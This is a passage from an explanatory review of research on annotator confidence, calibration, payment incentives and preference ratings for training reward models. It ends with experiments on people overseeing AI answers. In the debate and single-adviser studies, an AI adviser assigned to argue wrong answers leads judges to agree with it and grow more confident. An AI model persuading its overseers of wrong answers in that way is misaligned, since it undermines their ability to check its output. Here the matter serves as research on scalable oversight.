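| Soft labels from confidence | 74.5 | 71.1 |
| Soft labels from recalibrated confidence | 75.2 | 70.4 |

Using workers' stated confidence helped on both datasets, but recalibrating it raised the score by 0.7 points on one and lowered it by 0.7 on the other. The researchers attribute the drop to the larger number of categories and the smaller overlap between annotators. Step 1 may also have contributed. The differences could also be due to chance, since results varied a lot with the items in the test set.

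The test sets may also have made the methods that used confidence look better than they are. They consisted mainly of items that annotators had agreed on with high confidence, so the results show little about harder items. The annotators also gave ratings, such as 1 to 5, rather than probabilities. The researchers converted these ratings to numbers between 0.6 and 1, choosing the conversion that produced the best models.

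Agreement is also an imperfect substitute for the truth. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad annotators who agree with one another will look reliable.

### When few items have two annotators

In *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024) tried the same recalibration on a dataset with little overlap between annotators. Six computer science students read about 2,100 social media posts, each paired with a known false claim about the war in Ukraine. They judged whether the post repeated the claim and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. To cover more posts in the time available, the researchers planned to give only a third of the posts two annotators.

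They compared recalibration with a simpler method, which gave each annotator one weight. Half of the weight came from how well the annotator agreed with others, and half from how well they agreed with their own earlier labels when they relabelled some of the posts two weeks later.

| Labels used for training (macro-F1, 0 to 1) | BERT-type model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| One category per post, unweighted | 0.699 | 0.738 |
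| Soft labels from confidence | 0.691 | 0.730 |
| Soft labels weighted by annotator reliability | 0.740 | 0.756 |
| Soft labels from recalibrated confidence | 0.627 | 0.638 |

Recalibration did worst with both models. Cook and colleagues had expected this because the method depends on overlap between annotators. Step 2 multiplies the odds of a label by *A* divided by *B*, so the correction can halve if an annotator happens to disagree with a colleague on six shared posts instead of three.

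Weighting annotators by reliability gave the best results, but the evidence that the weights mattered is weak. The weights ranged from 0.96 to 1.04, so the most reliable annotator counted only 8% more than the least reliable. A difference that small is unlikely to have raised the BERT-type model's score by 0.049 on its own. The gain over unweighted labels was statistically significant for that model but not for Llama, and the researchers had picked the best of several weighting methods for the comparison.

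Soft labels made from uncorrected confidence did no better than plain labels, unlike in the earlier study. These annotators were often inconsistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.59 with one another and 0.71 with their own earlier labels. An annotator's stated confidence may not mean much if they would label the same item differently two weeks later.

### Unskilled annotators and misleading types of answer

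Machine-learning researchers disagree about how much to trust annotators' confidence. Collins and colleagues argue that people can report their uncertainty reliably if researchers ask carefully. Others cite the Dunning–Kruger effect and worry that the least skilled annotators overrate themselves the most.

Both could be right, because the labels an unskilled worker is more sure of may be correct more often than the rest, even if all the worker's stated probabilities are too high. Confidence would then help developers choose between labels from the same worker, but it could mislead them when they compare workers.

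Direct evidence from paid work is scarce. *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) studied 483 bookkeepers who checked an AI system's categories for financial transactions. It identified an "overconfident" group among those who rarely revised their own decisions. Only 5.2% of this group's corrections survived later review by colleagues, compared with 99.2% for the "experts". The "overconfident" group was also slightly faster and more decisive.

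This shows that decisiveness can be a poor guide to accuracy, but it is weak evidence about stated confidence. The researchers inferred how sure the bookkeepers were from how they worked, without asking them. The researchers also defined the two groups by whether corrections survived, so a large difference was inevitable. About 99% of all corrections survived, so the "overconfident" group probably made very few of them.

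Calibration can also depend on which answer is right. In *LOUC* (Solomon and Shraga, 2023), 147 people each judged whether the columns in 30 pairs, drawn from two databases, held the same kind of information. They answered on a scale from 0 (certainly not a match) to 100 (certainly a match). Half of the pairs matched, but people called 63% of all pairs matches. They were therefore right about 26 percentage points more often on true matches than on true non-matches, although they were about equally confident on both.

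Solomon and Shraga's results suggest that people were right on roughly three quarters of the matches and half of the non-matches. People's average confidence was about 75%, so they were well calibrated on the matches and overconfident by about 25 points on the non-matches. Solomon and Shraga conclude that people were better calibrated on the non-matches because the paper rescales confidence, so that a 50–50 guess counts as zero and being 75% sure counts as 50%. Average confidence on that scale was about 51%, which is close to people's accuracy on the non-matches.

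A developer cannot correct for this directly, because the true answer is unknown, but can check "match" and "no match" answers separately. By the same rough estimate, about 61% of "match" answers were right. The share would be lower in ordinary databases, where few pairs match. For example, two tables with ten columns each have 100 possible pairs, of which perhaps ten match. If people judged these pairs as well as they judged the pairs in the study, about 15% of their "match" answers would be right.

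### Are combined labels calibrated?

Even if no worker states a confidence, their combined votes imply one. A developer might read seven votes out of ten for a label as a 70% chance that it is right. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, checked such probabilities on 39 datasets labelled by people. Vote shares were generally underconfident, with an average gap of 12.0 percentage points between the implied probability and the accuracy.

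Suppose ten workers choose between two labels, and each is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. When they split seven to three, the majority is right about 97% of the time, although its share of the vote is only 70%. With many more workers, the majority is almost always right, but its share stays near 70%. Singer and colleagues prove that, in very large crowds, vote shares are calibrated only if the workers' average accuracy is close to 100%.

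More sophisticated methods were overconfident instead. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each worker's error rates from the pattern of agreement, then uses them to work out how likely each label is. Its average gap was 13.6 points. The method assumes that workers make errors independently, so its confidence is too high when they share mistakes.

A developer who has some known answers can use them to correct these probabilities. Singer and colleagues used temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. This reduced the average gap to 5.9 points for Dawid–Skene, but only to 10.6 points for vote shares.

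The study used plain votes, but averaging stated probabilities causes similar underconfidence. Suppose there are two possible labels, and two workers are each 80% sure of the same one for independent reasons. The average is 80%, but the label has about a 94% chance of being right. The soft labels of Collins and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues are averages of this kind. They can still be good for training, but a developer should not read them as the probability that a label is right.

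### When annotators are right to disagree

Some items have no single right answer. For example, careful readers may disagree about whether one sentence implies another. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that a model is well calibrated on such items if its confidence matches the share of annotators who would choose the label. If 70% of them would choose it, the model should be 70% confident.

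Developers usually calibrate models against the majority label instead. Tao and colleagues showed the effect of this with synthetic data, in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of items and agreed on the rest. Calibrating a model against majority labels reduced its calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11%, measured against those labels. Measured against the labels of randomly drawn annotators, the error rose from 6.26% to 9.64%, because the model had learned to be nearly certain about items that divided the annotators.

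Fixing this does not take many labels per image. On images each labelled by about 51 people, calibrating a model against the majority labels left an error of 4.29%. Calibrating it against one randomly chosen person's label for each image reduced the error to 1.53%, and using everyone's labels reduced it only slightly further, to 1.51%.

Tao and colleagues studied the confidence of models, but people's stated confidence is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose 70% of dermatologists would call a mole malignant, and one of them says "malignant, 95% sure". The 95% could be the chance that most dermatologists would agree, that a randomly chosen colleague would agree, or that a biopsy would confirm the diagnosis. Most dermatologists would agree, but a randomly chosen colleague would do so only 70% of the time, and a biopsy might show that the majority is wrong. Whether the dermatologist is overconfident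 depends on which meaning we choose. Collins and colleagues made their question clearer by asking people to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond.

### Paying people to report honestly

Crowd workers usually earn a fixed amount per item, so they have no financial reason to admit that they are guessing. A developer can mix in some questions with known answers and pay according to the Brier score or another rule under which workers earn the most, on average, by reporting their true confidence. Many such rules exist, and Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, looked for one that pays as little as possible to people who answer at random.

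In one example, a task contains three hidden test questions, and workers can answer "I'm not sure" to any question. The payment starts at 10 cents and doubles for each test question the worker gets right. A wrong answer to any test question reduces it to zero, and "I'm not sure" leaves it unchanged. Someone who gets all three right earns 80 cents.

If a worker has a probability *p* of being right, answering multiplies their expected payment by 2*p*, which raises it only if *p* is above 50%. Two-choice questions need a higher threshold, because a blind guess has a 50% chance of being right. To set a different threshold *T*, the developer multiplies the payment by 1/*T* for each right answer. With *T* at 80%, each right answer increases the payment by 25%.

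Shah and Zhou proved that this is the only rule that gives workers the right incentive and also pays nothing to someone whose attempted test answers are all wrong. A worker whose confidence is exactly *T* must expect the same payment from answering and from skipping, whatever happened on the other questions:

```
T × pay if right + (1 − T) × pay if wrong = pay if skipped
```

If a worker gets one test question wrong and skips the others, all of the worker's attempted answers are wrong, so the payment is zero. The equation implies that if the worker had also answered one of the skipped questions, the payments for a right and a wrong answer would have to average to zero. Payments cannot be negative, so both are zero. Repeating the argument for each skipped question shows that one wrong answer always reduces the payment to zero. If there are no wrong answers, the equation implies that each right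 answer multiplies the payment by 1/*T*.

The rule is much harder to exploit than one that adds up a reward for each question. In the example with three test questions, someone who guesses at random on two-choice questions earns 10 cents on average, compared with 40 cents under an additive rule with the same maximum payment.

Shah and Zhou report that the error rate often fell by half or more, at the same or lower cost, in preliminary experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk with over 900 worker-task pairs. Some of this drop is expected when people skip the questions they find hardest, and a developer still has to get those labels from someone else.

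The proof assumes that workers try to earn as much as possible on average. A cautious worker may skip questions they are fairly sure about, because one mistake costs them everything. The scheme can also work with several levels of confidence, such as "moderately sure" and "absolutely sure", but workers then have to keep track of more thresholds.

Even a perfect incentive reveals only what people believe. With the threshold at 80%, a worker who feels 90% sure but is right 65% of the time will honestly choose to answer. They expect each answer to raise their payment by about 12% on average, but each one lowers it by about 19%. The developer would still have to use the results on the test questions to recalibrate the worker's confidence.

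## Preference strength in the training of language models

When annotators compare two pieces of a language model's writing, developers often ask them how much better the preferred one is. There is usually no answer key to check these judgments against. Some developers give strong preferences more weight when they train the reward model. An annotator who tends to say "significantly better" then has more influence than one who tends to say "slightly better", whether or not the first annotator's judgments are more reliable.

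### What "significantly better" can mean

An annotator who calls an answer "significantly better" may mean that the gap in quality is large, that they are certain of their choice, or that they expect almost everyone to agree. The rating also depends on how the person uses scales, since some people pick the strongest option whenever they can. The quiz results from Beijing and Michigan suggest that this habit may differ between countries.

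A strong preference can mean that one answer is much better, that the annotator is sure which is better, or that the annotator expects others to agree, and one of these can be true without the others. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, an annotator can be certain which is better and expect everyone to agree, even though it is only slightly better. If two answers recommend different doses of a drug, one may be far better, but an annotator who doesn't know the right dose can only guess which. Someone may also find one of two jokes much funnier while knowing that most people would choose the other.

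Some rating scales don't separate how much better one answer is from how sure the annotator is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the middle of its scale both for annotators who find two answers about equal and for those who are unsure which is better. Someone certain that the answers are equally good therefore gives the same rating as someone who has no idea.

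*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. This gives the label one meaning, expected agreement, which a developer could check by asking more people. But it also asks annotators to predict other people's preferences rather than report their own. People can be poor at this, as in the example of Pennsylvania's capital.

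### What developers have collected

For Llama 2, Meta's annotators chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". Meta collected four similar levels for Llama 3 but, according to Liu and colleagues, treated the top two as the same and discarded every comparison with a lower rating. This keeps choices that were close to guesses out of the training data, but wastes judgments that Meta had paid for. It also removes more of the work of cautious annotators than of bold ones, even if both groups choose the same answers.

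The public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 record preference strength on seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). MultiPref, another public dataset, separately records the annotator's confidence, with four options from "absolutely confident" to "random guess". Developers don't always use such detail. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that standard methods reduce the votes on each pair of answers to a single majority label.

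### Weights, soft labels and margins

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If answer A scores *d* points higher than answer B, the probability that a person prefers A is:

```
σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))
```

A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1.10 gives 75%, and a gap of 2.94 gives 95%. When an annotator chooses A, training adjusts the scores to lower the loss, −ln σ(*d*), which shrinks as A's lead grows. Developers can put the strength of the preference into this loss in three ways:

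```
Weight:       −w ln σ(d)
Soft label:   −q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln σ(−d)
Margin:       −ln σ(d − m)
```

A weight *w* changes how much a comparison counts, but not its target. HelpSteer2 used weights of 1, 2 and 3 for increasingly strong preferences. Weights matter most when annotators disagree. Suppose three annotators call A slightly better, with a weight of 1 each, and a fourth calls B significantly better, with a weight of 3. Without weights, the best-fitting gap between A and B would be 1.10, because 75% of the annotators chose A. With weights, each side has a total of 3, so the best-fitting gap is zero.

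With a soft label *q*, the loss is lowest when σ(*d*) equals *q*, so the fitted gap is ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example soft labels for four levels of preference. These labels correspond to gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

Miscalibration therefore directly affects soft labels. If annotators say they are 95% sure, but other people uphold only 75% of those choices, the reward model would learn a gap of 2.94 instead of 1.10 and overrate the chosen answers by 1.84 points. Training a language model on these scores will then over-reward whatever made the annotators so sure.

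A margin *m* requires the chosen answer to lead by an extra amount. Llama 2's developers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for their four levels of preference strength. Margins can exaggerate the gap between two answers even when annotators often disagree. If 75% of annotators prefer A, 25% prefer B, and all of them say "significantly better", a margin of 3 raises the best-fitting gap from 1.10 to about 3.70. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap that large would mean that about 98% of people prefer A.

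A developer can correct a soft label by replacing the stated 95% with the observed 75%. Weights and margins have no natural correction, because a rating of "3" doesn't correspond to a frequency that a developer could check. Afsharrad and colleagues object to all three methods because developers must choose the numbers by hand, without a model of how people assign ratings.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that bigger differences in quality produce more agreement. This assumption fails in the spelling mistake example, where almost everyone would choose the correct version, so the reward model would learn a large gap between two nearly identical answers. The learned gap can also be too small because, as Fang and colleagues point out, the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap. Two poems that sharply divide readers therefore appear almost equal in quality.

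One response is to give each answer both an average score and a spread, which measures how much opinions of it vary. But comparisons alone cannot determine both. If two answers' averages differ by 1 and each answer has a spread of 1, about 76% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and the same is true if the difference and both spreads are 3. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels for each answer, which show whether it is above a low and a high threshold of quality. If 84% of people put an answer above the low threshold and 50% put it above the high one, its average is at the high threshold and its spread equals the distance between the two. If the 50% stays the same but only 69% put it above the low threshold, the spread is twice as large. In their experiments, they built these labels from the scores of other reward models and AI judges.

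### Learning what the ratings mean

Afsharrad and colleagues learn the meaning of each rating from the data. Their method finds thresholds that divide the possible score gaps into levels. For example, if the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on either side of zero and A leads B by 1 point, annotators will call A "significantly better" 12% of the time, "better" 26%, "slightly better" 24% and "about equal" 20%. The other 18% of the time, they will call A worse.

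They used human ratings to train three language models as reward models, once on HelpSteer2 and once on HelpSteer3. They then tested how often each reward model scored the better of two answers higher in two standard benchmarks. The table averages their results over the six combinations of model and dataset.

| How training used the ratings | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.768 | 0.620 |
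| Soft labels | 0.738 | 0.599 |
| Margins | 0.754 | 0.628 |
| Learned thresholds | 0.785 | 0.638 |

Learned thresholds did best on average, but they beat the best of the other three methods in only 7 of the 12 comparisons. Every method in the table used the ratings, so the table cannot show whether the ratings helped. For one combination, Afsharrad and colleagues also tested a plain Bradley–Terry model that ignored strength. It made 433 errors on RewardBench, compared with 282 for learned thresholds. This is encouraging, but learned thresholds also had their largest lead over the other methods in that combination.

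They also report that the average error shrank by 87%, from a score gap of 3.83 in the wrong direction to 0.50. This drop is harder to interpret because reward scores have no fixed units, so a reward model that gives smaller scores overall will also make smaller errors.

Learned thresholds can cope with some misuse of the scale. When the researchers shifted every rating by one level, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original ratings. But the method applies the same thresholds to every annotator, so it cannot correct for one person who says "significantly better" where another would say "slightly better".

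### Comparing two comparisons

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing an annotator two comparisons and asking which has the clearer winner, instead of using a rating scale. If A beats B more clearly than C beats D, the current score gap between C and D becomes the margin by which A's score has to exceed B's. The margin therefore doesn't depend on how freely an annotator uses the word "significantly".

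In the experiments, however, these judgments came from AI models rather than people. In the main experiment, the researchers calculated them from scores that AI models had given each answer. In a smaller one, with 5,000 comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini made them. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

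They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4. In the main experiment, the length-adjusted win rate was 11.7% with plain DPO, 12.4% with margins taken directly from the AI scores, and 14.2% with the new method. In the smaller experiment, the rates were 8.9%, 11.8% and 12.4%, in the same order.

Oddly, the new method did better than the scores it came from, even though knowing which gap is larger gives a developer less information than knowing both gaps. One possible reason is that clear comparisons appeared more often in the new training data, which in effect gave them extra weight. A second version, which represented every comparison equally, predicted preferences in new data much better than plain DPO (80.0% correct compared with 71.2%) but won only 12.3% of the time on AlpacaEval 2. Learning more from weak preferences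 may help a model predict people's choices without helping it write better answers.

### Simulated ratings and Reddit votes

Liu and colleagues tested finer scales with simulated annotators. They treated a large reward model's predictions as the true share of people who would prefer each answer, and generated ratings that matched this share on average. For example, if 80% of people would prefer A, a simulated annotator with three options rates A "better" (1) 60% of the time and "same" (0.5) 40% of the time, which averages 0.8.

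Finer rating scales helped mostly on unfamiliar prompts. On these, the smaller of two reward models was right 76.7% of the time after training on two-level ratings, 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with the exact shares. On prompts like those in the training data, the differences were about half a percentage point or less.

The simulated ratings were designed to be right on average, so the experiment cannot show whether people's ratings would be too. If real annotators exaggerate, a finer scale gives them more ways to do so, and the extra detail could make the reward model worse.

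*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from people, though not from their stated confidence. The method uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn differences in quality into soft labels. In one dataset, the measure of quality was the net number of positive votes Reddit users gave each answer. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 6.84 out of 10 on a chat test before this training. Plain DPO lowered its score to 6.49, while the soft labels raised it to 7.23. In another dataset, where GPT-4 had rated the answers, soft labels raised the score only from 7.40 to 7.53.

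The Reddit result suggests that strength of preference can be useful when it comes from many people's choices. Users voted for or against answers without saying how sure they were. Votes are an imperfect measure of quality, since an answer can collect more votes when more people see it.

### Test questions with known answers

Developers can check annotators by hiding test questions among the rest, as in Shah and Zhou's payment scheme. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) that such questions should have a clear answer and look like ordinary ones. If people are evenly split on a question, a careful annotator looks no different from one who picks at random. If a question is obviously a test, annotators can answer it carefully and rush through everything else.

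Pairs of AI answers with a clear winner are hard to find by hand, so the researchers used a reward model to select the pairs with its most confident predictions. In most of six public datasets, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of pairs in the top tenth by confidence. The researchers suggest having experts check the selected questions before using them to test annotators. This seems wise, because an annotator who noticed a mistake that the model missed could otherwise fail the test.

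An experiment with 90 annotators compared realistic test questions with plain instructions such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who answered all the realistic questions correctly did better on the remaining items than those who made a mistake. This difference was larger than with the plain instructions, so the realistic questions were better at identifying good annotators.

When pay depends on a test, annotators who know the pass mark can reduce their effort until they only just pass. This keeps the result uncertain and makes a longer test less helpful. If annotators always worked equally hard, the chance of misjudging them would fall very quickly as the number of questions grew. The researchers recommend between a few tens and a hundred questions.

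Test questions of this kind are good for catching careless annotators but not for recalibrating careful ones. Suppose an annotator says "95% sure" on 40 test questions and gets 30 right. Their true accuracy when they say "95% sure" could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 86%, so the right score gap could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.8. The questions are also easy by design, so because of the hard–easy effect, a correction learned from them could raise an annotator's confidence on close comparisons, where it probably needs lowering.

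### Repeated questions

When a question has no right answer, a developer can still check an annotator by asking it twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as an alternative to comparing annotators with an expert, since they can legitimately have different preferences. The paper models an annotator as someone who considers some questions carefully and answers the others at random.

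Suppose an annotator answers the same questions twice, is careful 80% of the time, and always gives the same answer when careful. The annotator will be careful both times on 64% of the questions and will repeat an answer by chance on half of the remaining 36%, so 82% of the answers will match. A developer who observes 82% consistency can therefore infer that the annotator was careful 80% of the time. In practice, careful people also change their minds about close pairs, so low consistency may only mean that the questions were hard.

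Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found inconsistent ratings in existing data. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for instructions on sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems, although the requests differed only in wording. In 16.7% of 281 judgments of pairs with the same meaning, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

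When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Part of this difference may arise because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

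Annotators can also be consistent without having good judgment. An annotator who always chooses the longer answer will pass every repeat test. Two annotators who disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive will each pass too.

### Stated confidence against estimated reliability

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence directly against one of these alternatives. It used the MultiPref dataset, in which 227 people, some of them experts, compared 10,461 pairs of answers and rated their own confidence. Each pair had four annotations on average.

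Their own method ignores the confidence ratings. Much like the Dawid–Skene method, it estimates each annotator's reliability and the most likely winner of each pair. It drops pairs that come out as ties and gives the remaining pairs more weight when reliable annotators agree. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-one split between equally reliable annotators gets 0.59.

For comparison, the researchers kept the ordinary majority labels but removed annotations marked "not confident" or "random guess". They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each version of the data. Arena-Hard, the second benchmark in the table, compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, as AlpacaEval 2 does.

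| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 wins, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|
| All annotations, majority labels | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Low-confidence annotations removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Winners inferred from reliability | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| The same, with weights for agreement | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Estimated reliability did best. Removing low-confidence annotations helped slightly on both of these measures but lowered the unadjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 39.5% to 38.7%. The differences are small. Arena-Hard has 500 questions, so the gap between the second and third rows amounts to one question, and the gap between the first and last rows to about 15.

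The comparison was also a weak test of filtering by confidence, because the filter removed only about 4% of the annotations. Annotators said they were absolutely confident 69% of the time and fairly confident 27% of the time. The reliability method made much larger changes, treating 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% under majority voting. A fairer test would collect stated probabilities, correct them using each annotator's record on similar comparisons, and remove equal amounts of data under both methods. Nobody appears to have done this for preferences, although Cook and colleagues compared recalibrated confidence with reliability weights for misinformation labels.

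### Whose preferences gain

A developer can defend giving confident people more weight on questions of fact if they are right more often, but doing so on questions of taste gives them extra votes. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer a cautious answer and are 70% sure, while 40 prefer a blunt one and are 95% sure. Under the log-odds rule, the blunt answer wins by 118 to 51. Averaging the stated probabilities also reverses the majority, because the cautious answer gets an average of 44%.

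This might be fair if the 40 cared more about the result, but they might just be people who sound sure of everything, and the developer cannot tell which from the ratings. Confidence weighting could also reduce the influence of people with symptoms of anxiety and depression, even though they were no less accurate in the studies of metacognition. And it would favour groups and cultures in which people readily use the top of the scale.

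Confidence weighting may not help unusual opinions much either. If people are surest of popular answers on matters of taste, as they were in Koriat's studies, the extra weight will usually go to views most people already hold.

Reliability weights can also be unfair to people with unusual tastes, because methods based on agreement treat their preferences as mistakes. If 90 annotators prefer formal answers and 10 sincerely prefer informal ones, the 10 will look unreliable and lose some of the little influence they had. Huang and colleagues say that the "true preference" in their model is a statistical summary, not the one correct answer, but the 10 annotators still lose influence. Repeat tests avoid this problem because they compare each person's answers only with that person's own earlier answers.

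A developer who wants to use confidence without giving more influence to annotators who report strong preferences more often could give each annotator the same total weight and use their ratings only to divide it among their comparisons. Suppose one annotator calls all 100 of their preferences strong, while another calls 20 strong and 80 slight. If strong preferences have a weight of 3 and slight ones a weight of 1, the first annotator would have a total of 300 and the second 140. If both totals are instead set to 100, each of the first annotator's comparisons has a weight of 1, while the second's have a weight of 2.14 when strong and 0.71 when slight.

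This rule also removes any extra weight an annotator deserves for being more skilled, the same drawback Bang and colleagues found when they rescaled people's confidence. This drawback is likely to matter more when annotators check facts or code than when they choose between two poems.

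## People judging answers with an AI's help

Annotators increasingly have to judge answers they cannot check on their own. Developers can let them consult an AI, but it is the same kind of system that wrote the answers. In most experiments, this help makes people more confident, but it does not always make them more accurate.

### Exam questions and short stories

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested whether people could get reliable answers from a model that had knowledge they lacked but often made mistakes. One group answered four-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. Another answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. Each person answered 100 questions with a chat model's help and then 100 different ones alone, choosing one of five confidence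 levels from 25% to 100% for each answer. The results cover four people per task.

| | Exams, alone | Exams, with AI | Stories, alone | Stories, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57.2% | 75.4% | 48.6% | 76.8% |
| Mean confidence | 54% | 80% | 38% | 75% |
| Calibration error | 6 | 12 | 17 | 7 |
| Correct, confidence-weighted vote | 66.0% | 78.0% | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| Calibration error of the vote | 10 | 18 | 15 | 11 |

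Calibration error here is the average gap, in percentage points, between a confidence level and the percentage of answers at that level that were correct. The AI's help doubled this error for the exams and more than halved it for the stories.

These opposite results may have the same cause. On both tasks, the AI's help raised people's confidence by 8 or 9 points more than it raised their accuracy. Working alone, people had been underconfident by about 3 points on the exams and 11 on the stories. The extra confidence made them overconfident by about 5 points on the exams, but brought their confidence close to their accuracy on the stories.

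Bowman and colleagues combined the four people's answers by multiplying the probabilities each person gave to each option, which extends the log-odds rule to four options. On the exams, this vote was right 9 percentage points more often than the average individual when people worked without the AI, but only 3 points more often when they worked with it. On the stories, the gain was 1 point without the AI and 9 with it. Bowman and colleagues did not report results for a plain vote, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from the confidence ratings and how much from having four people.

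The vote was also less well calibrated than the individuals in three of the four cases. With the AI's help, it had the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions but was right on only 81% of them. All four people had consulted the same model, and multiplying probabilities exaggerates confidence when people share mistakes, as with the radiologists who all read the same misleading X-ray.

The experiment was small, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each task who had done far better alone than the rest. They also showed people the right answer after every question, which would be impossible if the answers were unknown. Their model was far weaker than today's, and by itself got only 57% of the exam questions and 59% of the story questions right.

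Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on exam questions when they had more than one exchange with the model. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. The longer conversations may also have been about harder questions. But if their suggestion is right, the gain in accuracy is weak evidence about whether people could tell when the model was wrong, and it would shrink as models became able to answer every question their judges can.

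### One AI adviser or two

An AI adviser can also argue for a wrong answer, and the judge may then accept it with confidence. One proposed safeguard is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared AI debate with advice from a single AI. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus. They gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, spent three rounds reading and questioning the AI's arguments, and then answered again.

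In the 448 single-adviser sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for a randomly chosen side, so it was right about half the time. In the 448 debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued against each other. The advisers could cite sources, but the judges could not read them themselves.

| Before → after | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Brier score | 0.266 → 0.335 | 0.272 → 0.231 |

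The judges' initial scores were slightly worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. Debate improved their scores to slightly better than 0.25, while the single adviser made them much worse.

These scores reflect how often people were right as well as how well calibrated they were, though Rahman and colleagues present them as evidence about calibration. The uncertainty term in Murphy's split of the Brier score depends only on accuracy. In the debates, it fell from 0.233 to 0.210, which accounts for more than half of the total improvement of 0.041. The rest came from confidence that matched the truth better. With a single adviser, the term barely changed (0.237 to 0.240), so nearly all of the 0.069 deterioration came from people's confidence.

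People moved towards whatever the single adviser argued. Judges agreed with the adviser's side in half of the sessions at the start, and the published figures imply that they agreed with it in about 73% at the end, although the adviser was right in only 49%. Judges could partly tell good arguments from bad ones. Those who started out wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time when the adviser argued for it, while those who started out right gave up the right answer 51% of the time when the adviser argued against it. Judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after a session still became more confident, by about 20 points with a single adviser compared with 10 points in a debate.

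The damage from a single adviser depends heavily on how reliable that adviser is. Suppose a judge always ends up 80% sure of whatever the adviser says. If the adviser is right half the time, the judge's Brier score will be 0.34, which is close to what Rahman and colleagues found. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, the score improves to 0.19. In a debate, one of the two advisers is always right, and the judge hears objections to both answers. Hearing these objections may work like writing down reasons against one's own answer, which reduced overconfidence in the experiment by Koriat and colleagues.

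The comparison is probably somewhat biased towards debate, because Rahman and colleagues did not assign people to the two methods at random. Everyone began with single-adviser sessions, and they then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The scores before each kind of session were almost the same, so the chosen judges did not seem to know more about the claims. But they had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments. Some confidence ratings were also below 50. These cannot be literal probabilities for a choice between two answers, and they distort the Brier score.

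### When the adviser is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested a more reliable adviser and got a different result. Each of their 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The researchers chose questions so that the AI's own answer was right on three of the four, and told participants that the AI was usually but not always correct. Participants gave a probability before and after questioning the AI. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both answers.

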